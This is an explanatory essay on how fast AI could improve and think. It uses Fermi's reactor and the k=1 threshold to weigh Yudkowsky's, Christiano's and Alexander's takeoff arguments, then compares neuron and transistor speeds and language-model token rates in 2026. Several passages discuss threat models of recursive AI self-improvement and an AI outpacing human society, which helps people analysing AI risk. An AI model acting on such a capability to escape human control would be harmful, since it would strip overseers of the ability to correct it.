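The formula for the period contains only the generation time and k, and both are properties of the pile. The doubling time doesn't depend on how long Fermi's team worked, so the comparison supports Yudkowsky's main point.

But his remark that the running pile kept to the timescale of nuclear interactions, not of human discourse, is wrong for the first reactor. The elementary events took between a trillionth and a thousandth of a second, but the output took about two minutes to double. That is long enough for a person to speak some 300 words, and Fermi had time to watch the recorder, make an announcement and decide when to stop.

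The pile's slowest essential step set its pace. Fewer than one fission in a hundred depended on a delayed neutron, but the reaction couldn't grow without those fissions, so the speed of the others hardly mattered. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* explains that the early reactors were easy to control because all of them depended partly on delayed neutrons. The speed of the most common step in a process is therefore a poor guide to the speed of the whole, and the same is true of AI research when a fast AI has to wait for an experiment.

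The slow step stops mattering, though, once the fast steps can sustain the process without it. Delayed neutrons govern the pace until k reaches about 1.0065, and are almost irrelevant a little above that. Whether a bottleneck will keep a process slow therefore also depends on how close the process is to working without that step.

The builders also partly chose how fast the pile ran. Smyth reports that the design was deliberately larger than necessary and that the pile worked when only part of it had been built. The builders could have kept adding layers, which would have made k higher with the rods out, but they stopped soon after the pile was large enough. Fermi had learned from years of research which value of k to stop at, though that research had no effect on how long a neutron takes to cross graphite.

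Yudkowsky later discussed delayed neutrons in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, written with Soares. It gives the two-minute doubling time, the k of 1.0006 and the narrow margin before prompt criticality, and says that Fermi's team knew about both prompt and delayed neutrons. These facts undercut the 2008 remark about timescales, but Yudkowsky and Soares use them to argue that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it, despite a striking lack of ordinary precautions, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. They add that Fermi might have been wrong, and that there would now be a Chicago Exclusion Zone if an unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 faster than anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium.

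### The threshold at k = 1

Yudkowsky's other lesson from the pile uses k differently. He wrote that there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. This claim is about whether the process continues, and it would be the same however slowly the neutrons moved.

Suppose that one improvement to an AI makes k further improvements possible on average, and that each of those does the same. The expected total is 1 + k + k² + …. If k is 0.9994, this adds up to 1 / (1 − k), or about 1,667 improvements. If k is 1.0006, which is above the threshold of 1, the sum grows without limit. The calculation doesn't include the time between one improvement and the next, so a process above the threshold can be slower than one below it. If each round took a month and k were 1.0006, the process would need 1,155 months, or about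 96 years, to double its output. If each round took a thousandth of a second and k were 0.9994, nearly all of the 1,667 improvements would come within ten seconds, and then the process would be over.

The difference between the two values of k also takes many rounds to appear. After 100 rounds, the process with a k of 0.9994 has shrunk by about 6% and the other has grown by about 6%. After 10,000 rounds, the first has almost vanished and the second is 400 times its original size. In Fermi's pile, 10,000 average generations took less than 14 minutes. If each round of AI research lasted months, the difference would not be visible within a human lifetime unless k were much further from 1.

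In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what a threshold implies for warning signs. Christiano had argued that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to enormously different results. He agreed that an almost critical pile existed before the first critical one, but said it existed "one hour earlier". He expected the AI that ends the world to be, among other possibilities, the first thing to exceed a multiplication factor of 1. Christiano called such models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. He thought that if an AI could explode in intelligence within a day, one built years earlier could have done so within a month, and the explosion would have started then.

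The reactor equation partly supports him. Because the period is the generation time divided by k − 1, a process that has only just passed the threshold grows very slowly. At k = 1.0001, output in Fermi's pile would have doubled about every nine and a half minutes, and at 1.00001 about every hour and a half. If k rises gradually, slow growth must come before any fast growth. For Yudkowsky's reply to work, k would have to rise quickly once it is near 1. This was easy in the pile, where one man could raise k by pulling a rod out another foot. With AI, whether k rises or falls after each improvement depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and a pile provides no evidence about those.

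"One hour earlier" also leaves out how much warning the physicists had. In a pile below the threshold, stray neutrons from uranium that splits spontaneously keep starting short chains, and the average number of fissions per chain is again 1 / (1 − k). That is about 100 at a k of 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999, so the count climbs steeply as the pile approaches criticality. Smyth says that the team took measurements throughout the construction to avoid reaching the critical size by accident, and that these let them predict the critical point. The crossing would have seemed sudden only to someone who didn't know what to measure. For AI, nobody has an agreed measure of how many further improvements an improvement makes possible, so in that respect Yudkowsky's worry still applies.

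In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander doubted that the threshold has any counterpart in AI. A pile loses neutrons when they escape or end up in nuclei that don't split, and k falls below 1 if it loses too many. Alexander saw nothing in AI that corresponds to these losses. He therefore considered any AI that can consistently improve its own intelligence to be already "critical" in some sense, and thought that what matters is how long each improvement takes. He imagined Elon Musk with an immortal computer for a brain, as able as his present one, and full access to its workings. Musk might eventually become superintelligent, but his first breakthrough could easily take years, and the next could take more or less time.

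Alexander is right that knowledge accumulates in a way that neutrons do not. If human researchers keep contributing improvements and each one leads to 0.5 more, progress continues at twice the rate that humans would manage alone. A k below 1 would therefore mean faster research without an explosion. The threshold can still exist when no knowledge is lost, as long as some improvements lead to no others, which researchers often see.

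More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have relied less on a particular number. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they say that feedback loops are a common cause of thresholds. They add that AI may also lack some other piece, such as better long-term memory, and that its abilities would suddenly come together once it had that piece. They write that, for all anyone knows, there could be a dozen such pieces. This is more modest than the 2008 claim, and so harder to test.

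### Was the nuclear case sudden?

Nuclear weapons are a popular example of a sudden leap in technology, and people often confuse that leap with the one in Fermi's pile. Grace (2015) separated the two in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Yudkowsky's analogy is about the change in a single pile from nearly inert to highly reactive. The leap in weapons was a change in what people could build. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent.

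A nuclear bomb, like the pile, has a threshold. It needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, and a weak version is hard to make. Grace thought this threshold could explain only a tiny part of the leap in weapons. Nobody knew that concentrating such material mattered until fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. She pointed out that ordinary explosives depend on chain reactions too. The leap came from the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in nuclei, with no other source in between, and she saw no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI.

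Whether nuclear weapons were a leap depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a jump in explosive power per kilogram, with Fat Man, the first weapon it assesses, about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. The early bombs were no improvement in explosive power per dollar. At 2014 prices, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself in 1920. In 1946 it cost about $16,800 from one additional atomic bomb, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole bomb project is shared among the nine bombs that existed by then.

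The price of a single bomb is unreliable because it comes from the answer a pilot reportedly gave an admiral before take-off. It also covers a complete weapon, while the price of TNT covers only the explosive. AI Impacts itself calls the evidence weak. Even so, the first bombs were clearly not thousands of times cheaper than TNT per unit of energy, as they would have had to be to match the jump in power per kilogram.

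A treasury might reasonably care about cost, but an air force that wanted to destroy a city with one aircraft needed explosive power per kilogram, and nothing before 1945 was comparable on that measure. Anyone who picks the measure after the event can make the same history look smooth or abrupt. A gradual trend can also have an abrupt effect. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year on a scale like IQ. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, changes society completely.

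The reaction in a nuclear bomb takes about a millionth of a second, but nuclear physics transformed the world much more slowly. The first reactor produced half a watt, and the first bomb test came more than two and a half years later. Most of that time was spent building factories, producing uranium and plutonium, and working out how to assemble each fast enough for a bomb.

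## The comparison of neurons with transistors

A transistor switches far faster than a neuron fires, but that alone doesn't mean a machine made of transistors thinks faster than a brain. Similarly, fast neutrons didn't make the reaction in Fermi's pile grow quickly. Yudkowsky gave no figures for transistors in 2008, but he and others have since given several.

### The ratios

The best-known figure comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 hertz, or 200 pulses a second, and that of a microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion clock cycles a second. The clock rate is therefore 10 million times the firing rate.

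Bostrom drew a fairly modest conclusion from this. He wrote that because neurons are slow, the brain has to do many things at once and can't quickly carry out a calculation with many sequential steps. He added that many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. He also thought the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, took the same factor further in 2022. He suggested that digital minds might one day operate 10 million times faster than people, which would give them 116 days of thinking time every second. To illustrate this, he showed listeners a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, shot from an arriving train. One viewer calculated that the film slows events down only 26 times, because it was shot at 1,300 frames a second and played at 50. Critch had tried the argument on about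 30 people, half of them with a film, and thought the film made them reflect for longer on what could go wrong. This is some evidence that the film is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the factor is right.

Some of Critch's readers found 10 million implausible but accepted 100. A comment in the online discussion *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* supports the lower number on the grounds that if chips are 10 million times faster than the brain, a hundredfold speed-up is possible even if the machine is very inefficient. The machine could take 100,000 times as many sequential steps as the brain for the same thought and still finish 100 times sooner. This use of the ratio is safer because it leaves a wide margin for factors that the ratio leaves out.

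Yudkowsky and Soares included such a margin in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with transistors that switch at least a billion times a second and neurons that fire 100 times a second, and suppose that the work of one pulse takes 1,000 transistor operations:

1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

Signals also travel faster in computers than in brains. Bostrom gives a maximum of 120 metres a second for axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's pulses. Signals in computers typically travel at about 200 million metres a second, which is 2 million times as fast if the figure for nerves is rounded to 100 metres a second. Bostrom used signal speed to work out how large a mind could be. If a signal must cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size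 of a dwarf planet.

### What the numbers count

A firing rate, a transistor's switching time and a processor's clock rate are three different things, and even "firing rate" can refer to very different numbers. Bostrom used a peak rate, but most neurons are silent most of the time. AI Impacts cites a 2003 estimate by Peter Lennie, who worked out from the energy that the cortex consumes that its neurons fire about 0.16 times a second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends this to the whole brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer part, makes up 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, then

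0.44 = (0.8 × 0.16) / r

and r, the average rate for the whole brain, is 0.29 pulses a second. AI Impacts has no great confidence in this number, but thinks the average is probably below 1.82.

| Figure used for the neuron | Times a second | Ratio to a 2-gigahertz clock |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate | 0.29 | 7 billion |
| Peak firing rate | 200 | 10 million |
| One response per millisecond | 1,000 | 2 million |

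The largest ratio, which uses the average firing rate of neurons, is the most misleading. A neuron that rarely fires can still respond to its inputs within milliseconds, just as a smoke alarm that sounds once a year still responds to smoke within seconds. The average rate mainly reflects how much energy the brain has available for pulses, so a neuron's response time matters more in a comparison of speed.

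A modern transistor can switch in a few trillionths of a second. A processor's clock ticks much more slowly because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors in each cycle, and arithmetic often takes more than one cycle. A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's passage estimated that multiplying two numbers can take about eight cycles, and that a low-precision multiplication circuit has about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each. By that estimate, about 20,000 transistors need several billionths of a second for one multiplication.

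A neuron does much more than switch on and off. It combines signals from thousands of other cells, and from as many as 100,000 in some parts of the brain, according to the psychologist David Rumelhart in *The Architecture of Mind*. In the usual simplified model, the neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. But in some real neurons, the branches that receive signals combine them in nonlinear ways, according to *Perspectives in Memory Research*.

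The time a machine needs for even the simplified version depends on how many circuits it has. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that each multiplication or addition takes eight cycles of a one-gigahertz clock. One circuit that handles the inputs in turn needs 16,000 cycles, or 16 microseconds. A neuron that fires 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds per pulse, so the circuit is 625 times faster. A machine with 1,000 multiplying circuits can do all the multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs over ten rounds. The whole calculation takes 88 cycles, which makes the machine more than 100,000 times faster than the neuron. But a single circuit simulating a million neurons would need 16 seconds to do what the neurons do in 10 milliseconds.

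In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil objected that a clock cycle doesn't correspond to any useful computation. A participant replied that a single neural pulse doesn't correspond to a useful piece of thinking either. Erdil answered that this was why nobody should use the comparison.

### The hundred-step rule

Computer scientists used the speed of neurons to work out how the brain must be organised long before writers on AI risk discussed it. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester made this argument in 1982, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) states it in full. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to perform a basic computation. If each step takes five milliseconds, half a second allows only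 a hundred steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time were far less general than people at such tasks and needed millions of steps.

Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, had already described this small number of sequential steps as the most obvious limit on how a mind could be organised. He and his colleagues inferred that neurons don't send each other complicated messages, because a cell can transmit only a few bits in the time available. The knowledge must therefore lie in the connections, so they called their models "connectionist". Rumelhart used the rule to reject any theory that needed many more than a hundred sequential steps to explain how people perceive something or retrieve a memory within a second, because he thought such a theory must be wrong.

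The brain makes up for the small number of steps by doing an enormous but limited amount in each one. Feldman and colleagues gave the example of a visual system with a separate unit for every line that could join two points on the retina. With a million points, it would need about 500 billion units, several times the number of neurons in the brain.

The rule is more useful for comparing people with machines than a ratio of rates alone, because it covers a complete act of recognition. A machine that followed the same hundred steps, and used 1,000 cycles of a one-gigahertz clock for each, would recognise the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second, 5,000 times faster than a person. Researchers would first have to learn what the hundred steps are, and the rule can't be used to estimate how long that might take.

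The calculation also holds only if the machine does everything within each step at once, as the brain does. Erdil cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and says that the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, performs about as many. If the estimate is right, a single H100 doing all of those operations would be no faster than the brain. Its transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but the chip would have to do in successive batches what the brain does simultaneously. The same technology could therefore give a speed-up of several thousand times or none at all.

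*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second or less, and uses Twenty Questions as an example. A player who thinks of something within a few seconds has chosen among about a million possibilities, and identifying the choice takes twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits. At the average firing rate above, the brain's 86 billion neurons produce about 25 billion pulses a second. Nobody could have guessed the 10-bit rate from the speed of a neuron, but it doesn't show that the brain computes slowly, because it measures only the choices people make and not the work behind them.

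The hundred-step rule supports a claim about what is physically possible. If engineers built the brain's broad, shallow design directly in circuits, with enough circuits to do all the parallel work at once, the machine could probably think thousands of times faster than a person. The rule doesn't predict the speed of any particular AI, which depends on that system's method and chips.

### A thousand operations per pulse

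Yudkowsky and Soares explain their figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their book. They are considering how quickly "the abstract work of human-style thinking can in principle be done", and they use current transistors as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics allows. They say the figure does not predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take.

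Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a deliberately naive model in which each neuron is either firing or silent. Transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits compute which will fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real pulses rise and fall at different speeds and a device with fixed circuits couldn't learn. They therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and have to change 1,000 times in a row for each pulse, which they consider a very generous allowance.

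The 1,000 operations cover only the information that a pulse carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus about how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. The simplified neuron with 1,000 inputs needed 88 clock cycles, which fits their guess, but the nonlinear behaviour of real neurons could add many more. The figure of 10,000 therefore comes from a plausible assumption, and nobody has measured it.

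In the book itself, Yudkowsky and Soares write more boldly that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster even if AI were limited to modern hardware. One critic called the passage an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false". Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he couldn't see what was wrong with it and asked for an explanation.

Some critics objected that a neural pulse involves far more than 1,000 transistor operations. One reasoned that a neuron has about 1,000 connections, that each requires at least one arithmetic operation per pulse, and that every arithmetic operation takes many transistors. This critic put the total well over 1,000 and wouldn't rule out billions. Harms answered that the number of serial steps mattered, not the total work, and he saw no reason why one pulse should need that many serial steps.

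Both had a point. The 1,000 multiplying circuits alone in the example contain about 20 million transistors, but the calculation takes only 88 cycles. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant clock cycles by "transistor operations", and the critic accepted that the passage could be read that way. On this reading, they were claiming that an AI running on enough chips could reach a far higher serial speed than any human. The critic thought it far from clear that such an AI could outwit human society, which is a different question. A participant who had earlier called the idea of drastically faster AI utterly false withdrew the objection.

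One critic estimated how a real chip would perform. If 7,000 neurons are all connected to one another, a table of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers can represent their connections. The critic calculated that an H100 needs about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles, to multiply two such tables, and treated this as the equivalent of one pulse. This overstates the arithmetic by a factor of 7,000, because multiplying two tables updates the network for 7,000 different inputs. A single update only requires multiplying one table by a list of 7,000 numbers.

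The chip would still have to fetch 49 million connection strengths from memory, however, and that could take much longer than the arithmetic. Harms's main complaint about the passage was that it ignores the time needed to move information, which might be a greater bottleneck than the computing. He added that wires still seem much better than nerves at moving information.

Harms didn't treat the 10,000 as a forecast either. He thought the brain was far more powerful and efficient than any current AI, and that a machine with faster steps wouldn't necessarily finish each thought sooner. When time didn't matter, it could use the extra speed to think more deeply.

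The critics were right about how most readers would understand "modern hardware". The claim is plausible for a purpose-built machine made of today's transistors, but false for the AI chips and language models that people use. Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they mean in the online material, but someone who read only the book could easily think the number describes existing computers.

### Heat, size and distance

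Brains are slow partly because faster signals take much more energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that an axon twice as wide uses twice as much energy, but its pulses travel only about 40% faster, so doubling their speed would take about four times the energy. Thinner axons would save energy and let neurons pack more closely, but below a width of 150 to 200 nanometres they become so noisy that they fire by accident. Transistors also become unreliable when they are too small, because a single stray atom can change how they behave.

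A commenter on Erdil's post argued from power density that machines could be much faster. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the silicon is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for the brain. Engineers usually use extra power to raise the clock rate, so the commenter expected that they could run the brain's computations many orders of magnitude faster once someone worked out what those computations were.

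This comparison leaves out the cooling that silicon needs. A solid block of such silicon the size of a brain would give off more than a megawatt of heat, which nobody could remove quickly enough. A desktop processor that uses 100 watts may need a cooler as large as a brain. With the cooler included, the power density is only about 0.1 watts per cubic centimetre, or ten times that of the brain.

An H100 chip draws 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, the estimated rate of the brain, which uses about 20 watts. At the chip's efficiency, a machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would need 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. A machine 10,000 times faster than the brain would need seven megawatts, which a data centre can supply. More efficient chips would reduce both figures, and idle circuits would increase them.

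In the same discussion, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, so that no connection would have to wait for another. The engineer calculated that an H100 has about 560,000 such circuits. A network with 175 billion connections, the size the engineer assumed for the language model GPT-3.5, would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer took the brain's speed to be one or two thousand steps a second and concluded that the machine would be one to two million times faster than the brain.

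Erdil replied that a version with as many connections as a brain would be too big for its clock. He assumed 10^15 circuits, which would take up about two billion times the area of an H100, or two square kilometres. All parts of a chip with a single clock must receive each tick before the next one, and no signal can travel faster than light. Across one kilometre, the maximum clock rate is therefore about

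300,000,000 metres per second / 1,000 metres = 300,000 per second

or 300 kilohertz. That is 300 times faster than a brain that takes 1,000 steps a second, and the advantage shrinks further if signals have to cross the chip several times in each step.

He conceded that a chip with such a slow clock might give off little enough heat for engineers to stack its circuits in three dimensions. Two square kilometres of silicon, in layers a millimetre apart, would fit into a cube about 13 metres on each side, and light could cross it about 23 million times a second. The machine could then run about 23,000 times faster than the brain, fairly close to Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. But the cube has no room for cooling or cables, and a faster clock would bring back some of the heat that made stacking difficult.

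The engineer answered that nobody would build this as one chip with one clock. It would consist of perhaps 10,000 smaller chips. Each group of chips would compute one layer of the network, and optical fibres would carry the results. Erdil thought that the delays between chips would slow each answer in much the same way. Dividing the chip leaves the distances in place, but a signal then only has to reach the next layer before the work can continue.

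How much this helps depends on the distances. The engineer imagined a 187-layer network that does what a person's brain does during a reaction of about 300 milliseconds. If each layer takes ten cycles of the H100's clock and the network has one metre of fibre in total, it responds in about a microsecond, nearly 300,000 times faster than the person. With 13 metres of fibre between consecutive layers, the signals take another eight microseconds, and the advantage falls to about 33,000 times.

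The brain's connections may be harder to reproduce in electronics than its switching speed. Feldman and colleagues noted in 1987 that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons, but they were more worried about connections. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component on an ordinary chip rarely connected to even six. Most AI chips avoid the problem by storing the connection strengths in memory and sending them through circuits that the whole network shares.

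The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the fully parallel machine soon, because developers can earn more from the same silicon and electricity by using them in slower systems that share hardware. A network built permanently into circuits would also become obsolete when researchers found a better one. Developers therefore accept a much lower serial speed than transistors allow. The speed of the systems they sell depends heavily on how quickly data moves between memory and the shared circuits.

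## How fast language models produce words

In 2026, a leading language model on its standard setting writes between 40 and 80 tokens a second. The fastest chips raise this to about a thousand for the largest models. At either speed, each token takes a million or more processor clock cycles, and much of that time goes to moving data.

### From one token to the next

A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in large tables, which in a big model are grouped into a hundred or so layers. To produce a token, the chips turn the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers, multiply that list by the first table, multiply the result by the next, and so on through all the layers. Each of these multiplications is a matrix multiplication. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts four per layer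 that have to happen one after another. Two belong to "attention", which brings in information from earlier in the text, and the other two transform the result.

The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, sends it to the user's screen, adds it to the input and runs the layers again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so writing a reply is like writing the ten-page story in the office example, where extra writers don't help.

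All of a user's prompt exists from the start, so chips can process its tokens in parallel and waste less of their capacity than when they write a reply. Erdil estimates that they do three to five times as much useful arithmetic per second when reading as when writing. Some companies now use different machines for the two jobs. The chipmakers Nvidia and Cerebras, for example, have announced a system in which Nvidia's chips process the prompt and Cerebras' chips write the reply.

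The user also waits for the network. A message to a distant server and back can take 100 milliseconds, but that delays only the start of the reply.

### Erdil's fifty tokens a second

In January 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil worked out how quickly this loop could run on the A100, then a common Nvidia chip for AI. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small. One that is big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. He assumed a model with 100 layers and two serial multiplications in each, since some designs do the attention step and the other step side by side:

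100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

At the A100's clock rate, 20 milliseconds is about 28 million cycles. Erdil wrote that a pass through the model could not take less than 20 milliseconds, and that this limit explained why nobody had seen language models run much faster.

Faster systems appeared within months. In August 2024 the software developer Simon Willison tried a Cerebras demonstration and got a reply at 1,833 tokens a second. The model was probably a small one, because Willison quotes the company's figures in *Cerebras Inference* (2024) as 1,800 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 450 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Cerebras later reported 969 tokens a second for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, and said that no frontier model had exceeded 200 on anyone else's hardware.

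The weak point in the estimate was the 100 microseconds. A multiplication takes that long when it is large enough to use the chip efficiently, but someone who cares only about speed can do smaller multiplications and leave most of the chip idle. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil gave both numbers in the same post, so he could have calculated a much higher limit. He also assumed ordinary chips, which keep the weights in separate memory, and one pass through the model for every token, but engineers have since found ways around both constraints.

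### Fetching the weights

A model's weights are usually too big to stay next to the circuits that use them. They sit in separate memory, and the chip has to fetch them again for each new token. This sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second. Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the chip fetches 8 terabytes a second. Fetching the weights for each token then takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can't write more than 80 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

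Fetching is faster when the weights are spread over many chips that each fetch their share at the same time. With 64 chips, it takes 0.2 milliseconds. But the chips must then exchange and combine their partial results after every multiplication. In Erdil's simplest formula, each exchange takes about 2 microseconds × (√(number of chips) − 1), which is 14 microseconds for 64 chips. With four exchanges in each of 100 layers, the exchanges take 5.6 milliseconds in total.

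| Chips | Fetching weights | Exchanging results | Time per token | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 12.5 ms | 80 |
| 4 | 3.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 3.9 ms | 255 |
| 10 | 1.3 ms | 1.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 335 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 5.6 ms | 5.8 ms | 170 |

In this example, about ten chips give the best speed, and even a customer with unlimited money would gain nothing by paying for more. The formula is crude, and engineers can connect large groups of chips in ways that make the exchanges quicker. But it still explains why nobody gets the speedups that an earlier theoretical analysis implied were possible, a puzzle Erdil raises at the start of his paper. According to that analysis, using eight times as many chips would quadruple the speed for only twice the cost per token, and this could be done repeatedly. It doesn't work in practice because the delay in each exchange grows with the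 number of chips.

Many recent models fetch less by using only some of their parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. At one byte per parameter and 8 terabytes a second, fetching all of them would take 200 milliseconds, while fetching only the active ones would take about 6. The saving shrinks when a machine serves many people at once, because different tokens need different parts of the model. If each token uses one of 32 parts and the machine is working on 100 replies, it needs about 96% of the parts on every pass.

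A long text adds to the data the machine must read for each new token. The machine stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them back each time so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, a text of 100,000 tokens requires reading 36 gigabytes of these results per new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, but all users share them, while each user has separate stored results. With more than about seven users with texts of this length, the machine spends longer reading their stored results than reading the weights.

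### Why most customers get the slow version

A chip can use each weight it fetches for many people's replies before fetching the next one. By Erdil's formula, an H100, the successor to the A100, can work on about 300 short replies at once before the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. In that idealised case, each person gets tokens as fast as they would alone, and the chip's throughput is 300 times higher. Serving one person at a time would waste nearly all of an expensive chip's capacity.

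Processing replies in larger groups slows generation when a model needs many chips, because every additional reply adds to the data that the chips exchange. A provider can therefore lower its cost per token by using larger groups, but each reply takes longer. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment on medical language models in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

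Erdil estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-4 as fast as possible costs more than 500 times as much per token as a sensible arrangement, for less than twice the speed. He took the model's design from an outside report, since OpenAI hasn't published it. In the sensible arrangement, 100 H100 chips generate 213 replies at once, each at 61 tokens a second, for $4.53 per million tokens. In the fastest arrangement, 460 chips generate a single reply at 106 tokens a second, which costs about $2,400 per million tokens at his rental price of two dollars an hour per chip.

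Bigger models are also slower, but speed falls by a smaller factor than size grows. Erdil finds that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, as long as every parameter is in use. If a provider can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Both predictions were close to the speeds that leading providers offered in 2024. Google's measurements of its PaLM models also fit the rule, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

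Customers seem willing to pay for speed. To match real prices, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with about the cube of the speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Later events are consistent with this assumption. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* reports that the leading laboratories now sell the same weights at several speeds and that demand for the fast versions is strong.

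### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding partly avoids the need to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks them in parallel in a single pass, since it doesn't have to generate them first. The software accepts each guess with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement token. This procedure gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

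Suppose that the small model guesses five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. By Erdil's formula, a round then produces on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens

If a pass takes 20 milliseconds for the large model and 2 milliseconds for the small one, the round takes 30 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds per token instead of 20. Erdil estimates that the method would double the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama at a similar cost. It works best on predictable text, because a small model rarely predicts surprising words correctly.

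### Speeds in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* that GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras' chips. That is up to 14 times faster than the standard service, which must then write around 54 tokens a second. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size. Cerebras (2026) says that both versions use the same weights at the same precision and differ only in hardware.

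The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2.6, so many companies can run it and outsiders can compare their speeds. Cerebras runs it at 981 tokens a second, a figure that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis checked. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), this was 6.7 times faster than the next fastest provider, which used ordinary AI chips, and 23 times faster than the median provider.

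| Model | Parameters | Tokens a second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 1 trillion | about 43 | calculated from VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | not published | about 54 | calculated from OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 78 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest provider on ordinary AI chips | 1 trillion | about 146 | calculated from VentureBeat |
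| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | not published | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | VentureBeat |

Anthropic also sells a fast mode. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* gives a speed of 68.2 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 2.5 times that, or 170, in fast mode. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026 and has since replaced.

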